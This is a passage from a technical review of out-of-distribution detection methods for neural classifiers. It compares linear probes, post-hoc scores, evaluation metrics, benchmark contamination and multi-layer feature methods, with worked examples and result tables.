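| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.606 | 0.524 | 0.560 | method | mixed |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.505 | encoder | encoder |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.502 | encoder | encoder |
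| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.493 | 0.502 | 0.506 | encoder | encoder |

When the probe is compared with cosine similarity, the best detector, instead of the detector average, both "method" labels become "mixed" and the probe's lead shrinks to 0.031 for refractive index and 0.040 for shear modulus. Yu and colleagues report both versions but base their main conclusion on the average. The best detector is the more informative comparison, because one working score is enough to show that the difference can be detected from ID data. The average also includes detectors that performed at chance, such as one that uses only the length of the feature vector.

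Task averages also hide differences between settings. To check whether the probe had found a real signal, Yu and colleagues shuffled the ID and OOD labels 100 times in each setting and retrained the probe each time. The real probe beat all 100 shuffled versions in only 16 of the 56 refractive-index settings and 16 of the 60 shear-modulus settings. If the other 44 shear-modulus settings averaged 0.5, these 16 would have to average 0.875 to produce the task's mean. Seven of the eight settings with a probe AUROC above 0.97 divided materials by whether they contained oxygen or a halogen. The features therefore seem to record a few of the rules very clearly and most hardly at all, even in the tasks labelled "method".

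### Can a network lose the difference completely?

Yu and colleagues explain the labels by the physics of each property. Refractive index depends heavily on which elements are present, so the network has to keep information about composition. Bulk modulus, the resistance to being squeezed from all sides, depends mostly on density and average bond stiffness, so the network can discard finer detail. The bulk-modulus and shear-modulus tasks contain the same number of materials (10,987) and use the same 15 rules, but only the shear-modulus networks kept a difference that the probe could find.

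The result for bulk modulus is still surprising. The network computes its prediction from the features, so the features must contain the predicted bulk modulus. Halides such as table salt are usually much easier to compress than carbides, so the prediction alone should help a probe recognise some of the groups. For the probe to stay at chance under all 15 rules, the ID and OOD materials would need similar bulk moduli under each one.

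The prediction errors are also unusual. For one network design, the average error on bulk modulus was 0.060 on ID materials and 0.061 on OOD materials, compared with 0.074 and 0.098 for shear modulus. We would expect equal errors and chance-level probes if the ID and OOD labels had been mixed up during data processing. There is no direct evidence of this, and the composition of the ID and OOD materials does differ in the source data. But comparing the measured bulk moduli of the two groups would be an easy check, and until someone does it, the "encoder" label for this task is weak evidence that networks discard the information.

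### Detection and prediction error

Yu and colleagues also found that detection works better in settings where the network's error is higher on OOD materials relative to ID materials. They measured this by dividing the average OOD error by the average ID error in each setting. Under the halogen rule, for example, one network's error on refractive index was 0.49 for ID materials and 1.56 for OOD materials. Under the nitrogen rule, the OOD error was lower than the ID error, at 0.26 compared with 0.33.

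In 153 of the 264 settings, the OOD error was higher. Among these, each doubling of the ratio went with a rise of about 0.18 in the AUROC of cosine similarity, and the ratio accounted for 45% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 27% across all settings. One plausible reason is that a large shift in the features both misleads the prediction and increases the distance from the training data. However, many settings share the same materials and rules, so a few rules could produce much of the pattern. Users also can't use the ratio to predict whether a detector will work, because computing it requires the true properties of the OOD materials.

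A detector that barely separates ID from OOD materials can still help somewhat with detecting large errors. Yu and colleagues measured how much the average error fell when they discarded the materials with the most unusual scores. They compared this with the improvement over random discarding that perfect knowledge of the errors would bring. The eight detectors they tested achieved between 14% and 37% of that improvement on average.

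### Why the probe's error isn't a strict limit

Li and colleagues call the linear probe's remaining error irreducible, meaning that no score computed from the features could remove it. That would be true of the likelihood ratio's error, but a linear probe can miss differences that other scores detect.

Suppose the ID features lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the OOD features lie evenly around a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. A linear probe projects both circles onto a line, where each group spreads symmetrically around the same point, so its AUROC is 0.5 whichever line it uses. Distance from the centre separates the groups perfectly, and a detector can learn the centre from ID data alone. The accounting would therefore attribute an error of 0.5 to the features, even though this distance score removes it.

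The 5% error for ViT-G/14 is therefore only an upper estimate of the features' share. A nonlinear probe could tighten the estimate. Yu and colleagues' benchmark includes one, a small neural network with two hidden layers, which can in principle separate the two rings. Its AUROC differed from the linear probe's by only 0.023 on average and did not exceed 0.629 in any setting of the three "encoder" tasks.

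This makes a simple nonlinear difference unlikely in most of those settings, but a probe can easily miss a real difference when it has little data. The phonon settings had an average of only 98 ID and 98 OOD test materials. With a fifth of them held out in each round, the probe trained on about 157 examples, while one of the network designs produces 256 features. The result also isn't evidence about Li and colleagues' ImageNet networks, whose features might differ in other ways.

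A probe can also make the features seem more useful for detecting new classes in general than they are. It may learn to recognise a particular OOD dataset, as Lee and Kang's probe did, while other new classes still overlap with the ID classes.

### Replies, and a fault that looks like a score problem

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version of the argument in *Position*, whose title limits the claim to supervised classifiers. Direct published replies seem to be rare. Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, responds to them in the preprint *Decodable but Not Detectable*, but calls the preprint's findings complementary and doesn't dispute their main argument. The preprint adds a mistake in the benchmark as a third possible cause of a large gap between probe and detector.

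A test of a document classifier, with memos as the OOD class, revealed the mistake. A probe separated memos from the other documents perfectly, but the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.555 and KNN had 0.634. The network had been trained on memos, and the detectors' stored features included them, so the detectors correctly scored memos as familiar. When Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.937 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.924 for KNN, and fell slightly to 0.985 for the probe.

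Balachandran isolated the cause in a controlled test with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, labelling some of their training classes as OOD. When the detector's stored features included those classes, the better of Mahalanobis and KNN had an AUROC of 0.25 to 0.78 across settings. When those classes were removed from the stored features, without retraining the network, the range was 0.81 to 1.00. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.96 in every case.

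Balachandran suggests checking a benchmark for this mistake whenever the probe reaches 0.95 and the better detector stays below 0.65. The rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate mistakes and wrongly flagged one of 32 correct settings. That setting used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, and the probe reached 0.953 while the better detector reached only 0.635. A correctly built benchmark can therefore also have a gap of more than 0.3.

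Most gaps in correct settings were smaller. Across 19 settings with images, text and documents, the gap was close to zero for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and between 0.02 and 0.10 for most near-OOD data. It reached 0.29 for a text classifier and newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. These gaps measure the score's share only roughly, because the probe used the network's responses when some of its attention heads were switched off, while Mahalanobis and KNN used its ordinary features. In one text setting, the Mahalanobis score beat the probe by 0.940 to 0.918.

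An earlier version of the preprint reported that the gap grows as OOD data become more similar to ID data, with a correlation of −0.79 between the gap and a measure of their distance. Balachandran withdrew this claim because the distance measure was a detector's performance, which made the correlation circular. With an independent measure, the correlation shrank to −0.035.

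## Does any score stay best across networks and datasets?

No score has performed best on every network and dataset researchers have tried. Changing only the training recipe, while keeping the same architecture and training images, can change the ranking.

### One architecture, 56 training recipes

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K. Some networks were trained on images altered to fool them (adversarial training), some on heavily edited images, and some by comparing images with each other before a classification layer was added. Others used newer training recipes designed for high accuracy. None were tuned for OOD detection.

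The eight OOD datasets fall into four groups. SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD, while iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are far-OOD. Handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing form an "extreme" group, and the last group is synthetic images that imitate problems such as a faulty sensor. Near-OOD data were generally the hardest, and average results varied less between networks on them than on the other groups. The extreme and synthetic images look least like ImageNet, yet results on them often depended most on how the network was trained.

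Earlier studies had found that more accurate classifiers are also better at OOD detection. In these results, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for networks up to the standard recipe's accuracy of 76.2%, and −0.08 for networks at or above it. Krumpl and colleagues call this a rise followed by a fall. But most of the low-accuracy networks were adversarially trained, so the rise may reflect that training more than accuracy. The correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, so it is weak evidence of a fall.

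Comparing individual recipes is more informative, because it shows that higher accuracy can go with better or worse detection, depending on how the network was trained. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of edited copies of each image, reached 77.6% accuracy and an average AUROC of 0.897 across all scores and datasets. The most accurate recipe, TorchVision 2, reached 80.9% but had an average AUROC of only 0.743. Two other recipes were almost equally accurate (80.14% and 80.15%), but their average AUROCs were 0.847 and 0.757.

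### Why the rankings move

Krumpl and colleagues examined four of the recipes more closely, using iNaturalist as the OOD data. MixUp blends pairs of training photographs and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with several other techniques.

| Recipe | Accuracy | FPR@95, maximum logit | FPR@95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
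| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

(The tests ran on the OpenOOD code, which treats OOD as the positive class, so these may be shares of ID images rejected instead of OOD images accepted.)

ReAct was clearly better than the maximum logit with the standard training recipe but worse with TorchVision 2. The newer recipes shrank the features and pushed more activations close to zero, which changed the pattern of high activations that ReAct's clipping relies on. Krumpl and colleagues retuned the scores' constants for each network, so an outdated clipping level is unlikely to be the cause.

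Distance scores such as KNN and relative Mahalanobis performed better, as did GRAM, a 2020 score that checks how activations vary together at several layers. The KNN and relative Mahalanobis results show that the penultimate features still contained a usable difference between ID and OOD images. Much of ReAct's drop in performance therefore came from the score itself rather than from complete overlap of the features.

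SCALE had the best mean rank of the 21 scores across the 56 networks, at 5.2, followed by GRAM at 6.5. The order of the two is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (4.1 to 6.2 for SCALE and 5.8 to 7.2 for GRAM). SCALE's results also varied widely. Like ReAct and ASH, it did best or nearly best on the standard network, which researchers usually use to develop and test new scores. GRAM's AUROC was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average on the other networks than on the standard one, and fDBD's was 2.2 points lower.

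An analysis of variance measured how much each factor contributed to the differences in AUROC. The group of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variance, the choice of network for 10% and the choice of score for 7%. The interaction between score and network accounted for another 21%. This interaction is the extent to which one score's advantage over another depends on the network, so a benchmark with a single network can't measure it. If score A beats score B by 10 points on one network and loses by 10 points on another, their averages are equal and the whole difference between them is interaction. Without the near-OOD data, on which most scores did poorly, the interaction rose to about a third of the variance.

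Krumpl and colleagues also tested four ViT-B/16 transformers. Distance scores again held up better than scores that edit activations, but four networks are too few to repeat the full analysis. Distance scores can also vary widely between networks, as they did across Janiak and colleagues' 22 transformers.

### Which scores lead as the shift grows?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the network and the number of classes. They trained VGG-13, a fairly small convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pre-trained ViT. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with classes merged into broader groups, and the 200-class TinyImageNet.

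They used CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, to grade how similar the OOD datasets are to the ID data. Two of their four measures compare the overall distributions of CLIP features. The third measures the angle between an image and the nearest ID class average, and the fourth compares the image with written descriptions of the ID classes. A clustering algorithm then sorted the datasets into near, mid and far groups.

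These grades depend on the ID data. House numbers and photographs of scenes from the LSUN dataset are both mid for CIFAR-10, but for TinyImageNet the house numbers are far and the scenes are near. OpenOOD v1.5 instead counts house numbers as far-OOD for CIFAR-10. Results for "near-OOD" data in two papers may therefore describe different degrees of similarity to the ID data.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the scores separately for each combination of dataset, training method and metric. They used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain, then compared every pair of scores, correcting for the number of comparisons. This produced leading groups of scores with no significant differences within each group, rather than a single winner. The table shows the scores that appeared most consistently in these groups.

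| Task | VGG-13 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mislabelled ID images | GEN, MSP | GEN, MSP and related entropy scores |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA, ViM |
| Mid-OOD | fDBD, cosine similarity, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Far-OOD | fDBD, cosine similarity, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA, ViM |

NNGuide multiplies an output score, usually energy, by the image's similarity to nearby training images, giving more weight to training images that have high scores. GradNorm measures how strongly the classification layer's weights would have to change to spread the prediction evenly over the classes. ID images usually require a larger change. Kernel PCA compresses the features with a nonlinear method and measures how much is lost.

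Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the pattern to neural collapse. On TinyImageNet, the VGG-13 features were close to collapse, and each class's average feature vector pointed in nearly the same direction as its weight vector, which suits cosine similarity. On CIFAR-100, where the two were less aligned, fDBD joined the leading group. The ViT showed weaker collapse on every dataset, so its class averages were a less reliable guide to its decisions.

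This explanation is plausible, but the two networks differ in both architecture and pre-training, so either could account for the change in ranking. The ViT may also have seen some of the OOD classes during pre-training, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge they didn't fully check. GradNorm did best on the ViT but was one of the weaker scores on Krumpl and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks, so it may not do as well elsewhere.

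The number of classes also affected how well Monte Carlo dropout worked, which runs the network many times (50 here) with random units switched off and combines the results. The best configuration with dropout beat the best one without it on all nine test sets for TinyImageNet, but on only one of nine for CIFAR-10. Most of the differences were small.

### Risk and coverage

The rankings in this comparison use AURC and AUGRC. Unlike AUROC, both measure how many failures a system lets through as it lowers its threshold and accepts more inputs. AURC is the area under the curve of the failure rate among accepted inputs plotted against coverage, the share of inputs accepted. AUGRC replaces that failure rate with the number of accepted failures divided by the number of all inputs. Lower is better for both. An OOD input always counts as a failure because the classifier has no correct label for it.

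AURC penalises failures with very high scores more heavily than AUROC does. Suppose two detectors each rank four ID images (I) and four OOD images (O) from highest score to lowest.

| Ranking | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| O I I I I O O O | 0.750 | 0.443 | 0.219 |
| I I O O I O I O | 0.688 | 0.333 | 0.234 |

The first detector is better by AUROC but worse by AURC. Its top-ranked image is OOD, so its failure rate is 100% when it accepts one image, 50% when it accepts two and 33% when it accepts three. AURC averages these rates, so one mistake at the top of the ranking raises it a lot. AUGRC divides the number of failures by all eight images, however many are accepted, so the same mistake adds only 1/8 at each step and the first detector is better, as it is by AUROC.

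AUGRC agrees with AUROC here for a general reason. If a share *φ* of the inputs are failures and the test set is large,

AUGRC = *φ*²/2 + *φ*(1 − *φ*)(1 − AUROC),

where AUROC is the probability that a correctly handled input scores above a failure. For a given network and test set, *φ* is fixed, so the two measures rank scores identically. But AUGRC can't be used to compare the difficulty of different OOD datasets, because even a perfect ranking has an AUGRC of *φ*²/2. For CIFAR-10 networks without dropout, the best reported value was 88 for Textures and 287 for house numbers (apparently in thousandths). Much of that gap probably arises because the house-number test set is several times larger.

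The choice of ID images can also change the ranking. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured OOD detection, they left out every ID image that the classifier had mislabelled, so that flagging ordinary mistakes would not improve a score's result. Krumpl and colleagues' results for the ResNet-50 networks show that leaving out these images helps MSP.

| Score | AUROC, correctly labelled ID against OOD | AUROC, mislabelled ID against OOD |
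|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| KNN | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 |

MSP is the best of the three scores when the ID set includes only images that the classifier labels correctly. The AUROC over all ID images is the average of the two columns, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. At 76% accuracy, that is about 0.85 for MSP, 0.88 for KNN and 0.90 for GRAM, which puts MSP last. Leaving out the mislabelled images makes sense for a system that should reject them anyway, but less sense for a detector of new classes, which should accept an image of a known class even when the classifier gets its label wrong.

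### Standings on ImageNet-1K

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), a second paper from the same group, compares scores on one benchmark. The table lists the six earlier scores with the highest average AUROC across three networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Each cell gives AUROC and FPR@95, weighting near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme data equally.

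| Score | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.899 / 42.3% | 0.889 / 52.2% | 0.895 / 40.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.886 / 47.7% | 0.880 / 55.6% | 0.884 / 53.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 36.4% | 0.871 / 57.6% | 0.862 / 52.8% |
| ViM | 0.855 / 41.4% | 0.882 / 49.5% | 0.835 / 50.5% |
| KNN | 0.856 / 51.5% | 0.848 / 66.6% | 0.862 / 51.0% |
| NCI | 0.846 / 52.4% | 0.862 / 61.2% | 0.846 / 66.6% |

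Mahalanobis++ has the highest AUROC of the six scores on every network, but it has the lowest FPR@95 only on the ViT-B/16. Mahalanobis has the lowest FPR@95 on the ResNet-50, and ViM has the lowest on Swin-T.

This ResNet-50 uses the TorchVision 2 weights, which helps to explain why scores that edit activations are missing from the table. On that network, SCALE had an AUROC of 0.690 and energy had 0.417, which is worse than chance. The order was reversed in the near-OOD figures that Yahiaoui and colleagues compiled for a ResNet-50, where SCALE was far ahead of Mahalanobis. The two sets of figures use different mixtures of OOD data, so the weights may not explain the whole reversal. But it is consistent with the change in ReAct's results when only the training recipe changed.

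Averaging over near-OOD and far-OOD data also hides how much harder near-OOD data is. In Regmi's tests, AdaSCALE's average FPR@95 was about twice as high on near-OOD data as on far-OOD data.

The ranking changes again outside ordinary photographs. Krumpl and colleagues tested the same scores on three medical tasks and four industrial ones. GRAM had the highest average AUROC on the industrial tasks, at 0.976, but scored only 0.365 on a medical task that used video from inside the body. An ensemble of Mahalanobis scores from several layers, with weights chosen using OOD data, averaged 0.984 on the medical tasks but only 0.544 on ImageNet-1K. Mahalanobis++ was more consistent, with 0.841 on the medical tasks and 0.961 on the industrial ones. PRISM, the multi-layer method the paper proposes, had the highest overall average.

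### How much of the overlap is faulty labelling?

Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet-1K objects in common OOD test sets. A detector of new classes should accept these objects, but accepting them counts as an error in the benchmarks.

Suppose a share *c* of the OOD images contain ID objects and score like ordinary ID images. If the detector's AUROC on the remaining OOD images is *A*, the benchmark will report

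(1 − *c*)*A* + *c*/2.

With *A* = 0.9, the reported AUROC is 0.80 when a quarter of the images are contaminated and 0.74 when two-fifths are. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the first proportion in their sample from Textures and the second in their sample from SSB-hard. A detector can therefore look much worse on SSB-hard than it would on properly labelled images.

Contamination can also raise a detector's score for rejecting known objects whose appearance has changed. If a quarter of Textures images contain known objects, a detector that treated them like other ID images would accept 95% of them, or about 24% of the dataset. In Peng and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-50, KNN accepted only 11.9% of Textures images. Unless they used a cleaned copy of the dataset, KNN must have rejected many images of known objects, presumably because close-up textures look unlike normal ImageNet photographs.

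Krumpl and colleagues inspected OOD images that PRISM had wrongly accepted. On ordinary photographs, many errors involved classes that differ only in fine detail, overlap between the ID and OOD data, or an OOD object that took up a small part of an ImageNet-like scene. On medical and industrial images, the errors often came from imaging artefacts or similarities in rough shape, texture and colour. The inspection was qualitative and covered a single method, so it doesn't show how common each cause is in general.

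A wrongly accepted image can belong to one of three groups, each with a different remedy:

- A contaminated image contains an ID object. The detector was right to accept it, and the benchmark should remove or relabel it.
- An ambiguous image has no clear correct answer, for example because a known object is barely visible in the background or because experts disagree about the class. The benchmark could report these images separately.
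- An image with true feature overlap clearly shows a new class, but its features fall where ID features are also common. Correcting the label won't help, and neither will a better score computed from the same features.

A clearly new image can also be accepted because the score doesn't capture how its features differ from those of ID images. Visual inspection can't distinguish this from true feature overlap, so it has to be followed by a test of the features, such as a probe.

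Inspecting only the accepted images also makes contamination look more common than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 OOD images contain ID objects, and the detector accepts 95% of these and 20% of the rest. It accepts 95 contaminated images and 180 others, so contaminated images make up 35% of the apparent errors but only 10% of the dataset. Removing them would lower the measured error from 27.5% to 20%. To estimate the effect on a real benchmark, researchers would need to check a random sample of all the OOD images as well as the accepted ones.

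Faulty labels are only part of the problem, because errors persist on hand-checked datasets. In Peng and colleagues' tests, every score in the earlier table accepted at least 40% of NINCO images as in-distribution, although much of that error may come from the scores. On ImageNet-OOD, even Li and colleagues' linear probe couldn't separate all the images, though a few labelling mistakes may remain.

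## Where can the missing information come from?

If ID and OOD images have the same features in the penultimate layer, a detector needs other information to tell them apart. The images usually contain this information. A detector can get it from other activations of the same network or from a second frozen network, or developers can retrain the classifier so that its features keep more of it. Each option departs further than the previous one from scoring a single frozen feature vector.

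### Earlier layers of the same network

A network computes each layer from the one before it and can discard information at every step, so overlap in the last layer doesn't imply overlap in earlier ones. In the earlier example, each input had two coordinates, *u* and *v*, and only *v* separated ID from OOD. Suppose the first layer outputs *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*, and the last layer outputs their average, which is *u*. ID and OOD then overlap completely in the last layer, but half the difference between the first layer's outputs is *v*, which separates them perfectly.

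PRISM, the multi-layer method from Krumpl and colleagues, combines layers as follows:

1. It takes the activations at several depths, such as the four stages of a ResNet-50, and averages each channel over all positions in the image. This gives one vector per depth.
2. It scales each vector to length 1, so that no layer dominates, and joins them end to end. For a ResNet-50, the joined vector has 3,840 values.
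3. Using only ID training images, it finds the 512 directions in which the joined vectors vary most.
4. For a new image, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class within those directions, and the squared length of the residual outside them.
5. It multiplies the two numbers and reverses the sign.

With 512 directions, an ordinary ID image has a squared Mahalanobis distance of around 512. If its squared residual is 0.1, its score is about −51. An OOD image with the same squared residual and twice the squared distance scores about −102, so it stands out. But if its squared residual were half as large, it would also score about −51. The product can therefore miss an OOD image when a high value of one factor is offset by a low value of the other.

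Joining the layers' features before measuring distance can detect unusual combinations of features across layers. Suppose two layers have one feature each, both with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9 among ID images. An OOD image with the values 1 and −1 is one standard deviation from the mean in each layer. Its squared distances in the two layers add up to 2, the same as for an ID image with the values 1 and 1. The squared joint Mahalanobis distance accounts for the correlation, and is 20 for the OOD image and about 1 for the ID image.

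Krumpl and colleagues' averages over photographs, medical images and industrial images are consistent with this. Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of 0.884 on the penultimate layer and 0.901 when they averaged separate scores from several layers. A Mahalanobis score on the joined vector reached 0.928, and PRISM reached 0.935.

Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, also compute one Mahalanobis distance from joined layers, but their main version uses only two. One is always the penultimate layer. To choose the other, they calculate the entropy (the logarithm of the effective rank) of the within-class variances at each layer and divide it by the number of features. They pick the layer where this value drops most from the previous layer, on the theory that the network compresses its representation there.

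Dividing by the number of features can make a layer look compressed just because it is wider. If the variance is spread evenly, the value is log(96)/96, or 0.048, for 96 features but 0.027 for 192, even though the network has compressed nothing. This affects Swin transformers, whose width doubles between stages, but not ViTs, whose layers all have the same width.

The joined vector also needs a larger covariance matrix, which is harder to estimate. Hossain and colleagues stabilise it by mixing in a multiple of the identity matrix, a technique called shrinkage. In a test of a ViT-B/16 on corrupted ImageNet photographs, adding the second layer raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.761 without shrinkage and to 0.844 with it.

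*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) stores the average direction of each class at each of the network's last three stages, and uses no covariance matrices. For a new image, it takes the highest cosine similarity to any class at each stage and averages the three values. An ID image with similarities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.98 scores 0.97. An OOD image with 0.80, 0.85 and 0.98 has the same similarity at the last stage but scores only 0.88. The method needs labelled ID images, though 5% to 10% of the training set is enough for good results.

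### Do earlier layers help with new classes?

Using earlier layers helps mostly on far-OOD data. The table shows the AUROC of a simpler score, then that of the multi-layer method. The PRISM rows average several datasets. The MM++ rows use NINCO as near-OOD and OpenImage-O as far-OOD. The networks in those rows were tested with ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet-1K in which some classes have far fewer images than others. The Prototype Fusion rows use the other CIFAR dataset as near-OOD and images of house numbers as far-OOD.

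| Method and network | Simpler score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | Mahalanobis++ | 0.809 to 0.761 | 0.923 to 0.943 |
| PRISM, ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | KNN | 0.808 to 0.741 | 0.815 to 0.885 |
| MM++, ViT-B/16, ImageNet-LT | Mahalanobis++ | 0.904 to 0.913 | 0.958 to 0.964 |
| MM++, EVA02-S14, ImageNet-LT | Mahalanobis++ | 0.884 to 0.821 | 0.961 to 0.875 |
| Prototype Fusion, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MSP | 0.888 to 0.879 | 0.936 to 0.989 |
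| Prototype Fusion, ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | MSP | 0.756 to 0.745 | 0.729 to 0.955 |

Near-OOD detection got worse in five of the six rows, which an overall average can hide. On the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50, PRISM and Mahalanobis++ have nearly the same average (0.900 and 0.899) when near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme data have equal weight, because PRISM's gains on far-OOD and extreme data offset its loss on near-OOD data.

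A likely reason is that early layers respond mainly to edges, colours and textures. House numbers differ from photographs of animals in these respects, but a new species of bird doesn't differ much from the known ones. For near-OOD data, the early layers may therefore add mostly irrelevant directions, and fitting a detector to ID data doesn't identify which ones to ignore.

Choosing layers using OOD images doesn't solve this in general. When Krumpl and colleagues fitted layer weights this way, shallow layers got the most weight for some tissue slides, intermediate layers for surgical video, and deep layers for ImageNet-1K. The weights differed even between SSB-hard and NINCO, which are both near-OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K.

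PRISM detected near-OOD medical images better than Mahalanobis++, with an AUROC of 0.854 versus 0.565 on surgical video and 0.762 versus 0.631 on tissue slides. But the near-OOD surgical videos show other procedures and instruments, and the near-OOD slides come from other domains within the same collection, so the gains may come largely from detecting a change of source or appearance instead of a new class.

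The same caution applies more strongly to MM++. Hossain and colleagues report consistent gains on "near-OOD" data, but their near-OOD datasets contain newly collected or altered (e.g. corrupted or stylised) images of the ImageNet classes, so they test covariate shift rather than new classes. On the EVA02-S14 transformer, MM++ accepted 42.5% of corrupted photographs, down from 65.8%, and 72.9% of NINCO images, up from 50.3%. Both changes make it a worse detector of new classes, because the corrupted photographs show known classes and the NINCO images show new ones.

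### What pooling throws away

In a convolutional network, each penultimate feature is usually the average of a channel's activation map, which records how strongly the channel responds at each position in the image. On a standard ResNet-50, the map has 49 positions. If one map has the value 1 everywhere and another has 49 at one position and 0 elsewhere, both produce a feature of 1, but their maxima are 1 and 49 and their standard deviations are 0 and 6.9. Either statistic can therefore separate the two images without using earlier layers.

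*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) either adds a multiple of each channel's standard deviation to its average or replaces the average with the maximum, then feeds the new features into an existing score. With a multiplier of 0.5, the feature is still 1 for the even map but becomes 4.5 for the peaked one. If the channel has a positive weight for a class, that class's logit goes up, so the image with the peaked map looks more familiar. This improves detection if ID images tend to have more peaked maps, and worsens it if OOD images do.

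On five far-OOD datasets, DAVIS with the standard deviation reduced KNN's average FPR@95 with a Swin-B transformer from 69.1% to 37.2%. Using the maximum instead reduced it only to 66.7%. Hassan and colleagues report a 25.09% reduction compared with the best earlier method, which had an FPR@95 of 49.6%. This is a relative reduction, equal to about 12 percentage points.

For near-OOD data, the reported reductions are 25.52% for Swin-B, 12.01% for ConvNeXt-B and 2.56% for ResNet-50. If these are also relative, the ResNet-50 reduction would lower an FPR@95 of 60% by only about 1.5 points. The improvement on Swin-B suggests that pooling can hide differences that matter for near-OOD data, but the size of the effect depends on the network.

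Catalyst, by Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, in *Catalyst*, leaves the features alone and multiplies an existing score by a factor computed from the activation maps. The factor is

*γ*(*x*) = Σᵢ min(*a*ᵢ, *c*),

where *a*ᵢ is the mean, standard deviation or maximum of channel *i*, and *c* limits extreme values. Suppose two images have the same energy score of 10, with channel maxima of (3, 3, 3) for the ID image and (1, 1, 7) for the OOD image. With *c* = 3, the factors are 9 and 5, so the scores become 90 and 50.

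Catalyst's best result with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K came from using the existing features better, as with the activation edits, rather than from recovering information lost in pooling. It combined ReAct with a version of Catalyst that uses the channel means, which are the ordinary penultimate features. This lowered the average FPR@95 on four far-OOD datasets from 21.9%, the best earlier result, to 17.0%. Using the standard deviation or the maximum instead gave slightly worse results, at 17.5% and 17.6%.

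On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the lost statistics did help with far-OOD detection. Catalyst with ReAct had an FPR@95 of 19.9% using the means, 14.3% using the standard deviations and 13.2% using the maxima. With CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data, Hassan and colleagues found only marginal gains over SCALE, which they attribute to the similarity of the learned representations.

DAVIS and Catalyst can only recover information that the network loses between its final activation maps and the pooled features, so they cannot separate two images whose final activation maps are the same. PRISM can also use differences that disappear earlier in the network.

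### A second frozen network

A different network may keep properties that the classifier discarded. Yang and colleagues use this idea in domain filtering, which is meant for classifiers trained on one kind of image. It has two stages, because the pretrained features of DINOv2 are good at recognising other domains but poor at recognising new classes:

1. Before deployment, the system runs the ID training images through frozen DINOv2 and stores their features.
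2. For each new image, it finds the distance to the nearest stored features. If the distance is above a threshold, it rejects the image as coming from another domain.
3. If the image passes, the system runs the original classifier and applies a class-based detector, which looks for new classes within the domain.

Yang and colleagues measured FPR@95 with pretrained features, here meaning the share of ID images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. It was 0.9% for images from other domains and 79.7% for new classes within the domain. A system for satellite photographs could use these features to reject almost every X-ray while rejecting few familiar photographs. To catch 95% of photographs showing an unfamiliar type of land, it would also have to reject most of the familiar ones.

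This pattern makes sense because DINOv2 was trained on varied images. Its features have to represent many kinds of image, so satellite photographs probably occupy a small region far from X-rays. Images of a new land type can fall well within that region. The 79.7% shows that distance from the ID images is a poor way to find the new classes, but it doesn't prove that the features overlap, because a probe trained on labelled examples might separate them.

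The two stages share one limit on false alarms. If the first accepts 99% of ID images and the second would accept 96% of all ID images, the system accepts at least 95% overall. The first stage therefore adds few false alarms if its threshold can be loose, which is possible when other domains are as easy to separate as they were here. But it barely helps with new classes in the domain, so performance on those depends almost entirely on the second stage.

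Domain filtering also depends on what data the second network was trained on. DINOv2's training data probably included many digits, textures and ordinary scenes, so the network may be less reliable for a specialised domain that was rare in that data.

### Retraining with a teacher

Teacher-guided training, Yang and colleagues' other remedy, tries to put the missing information into the classifier's own features. The classifier learns to label images as usual, while an extra loss trains it to reproduce variation in a frozen DINOv2 teacher's features that the class labels don't explain. This loss is meant to preserve properties that ordinary training would suppress. The teacher isn't needed after training, so classifying an image takes no longer than before.

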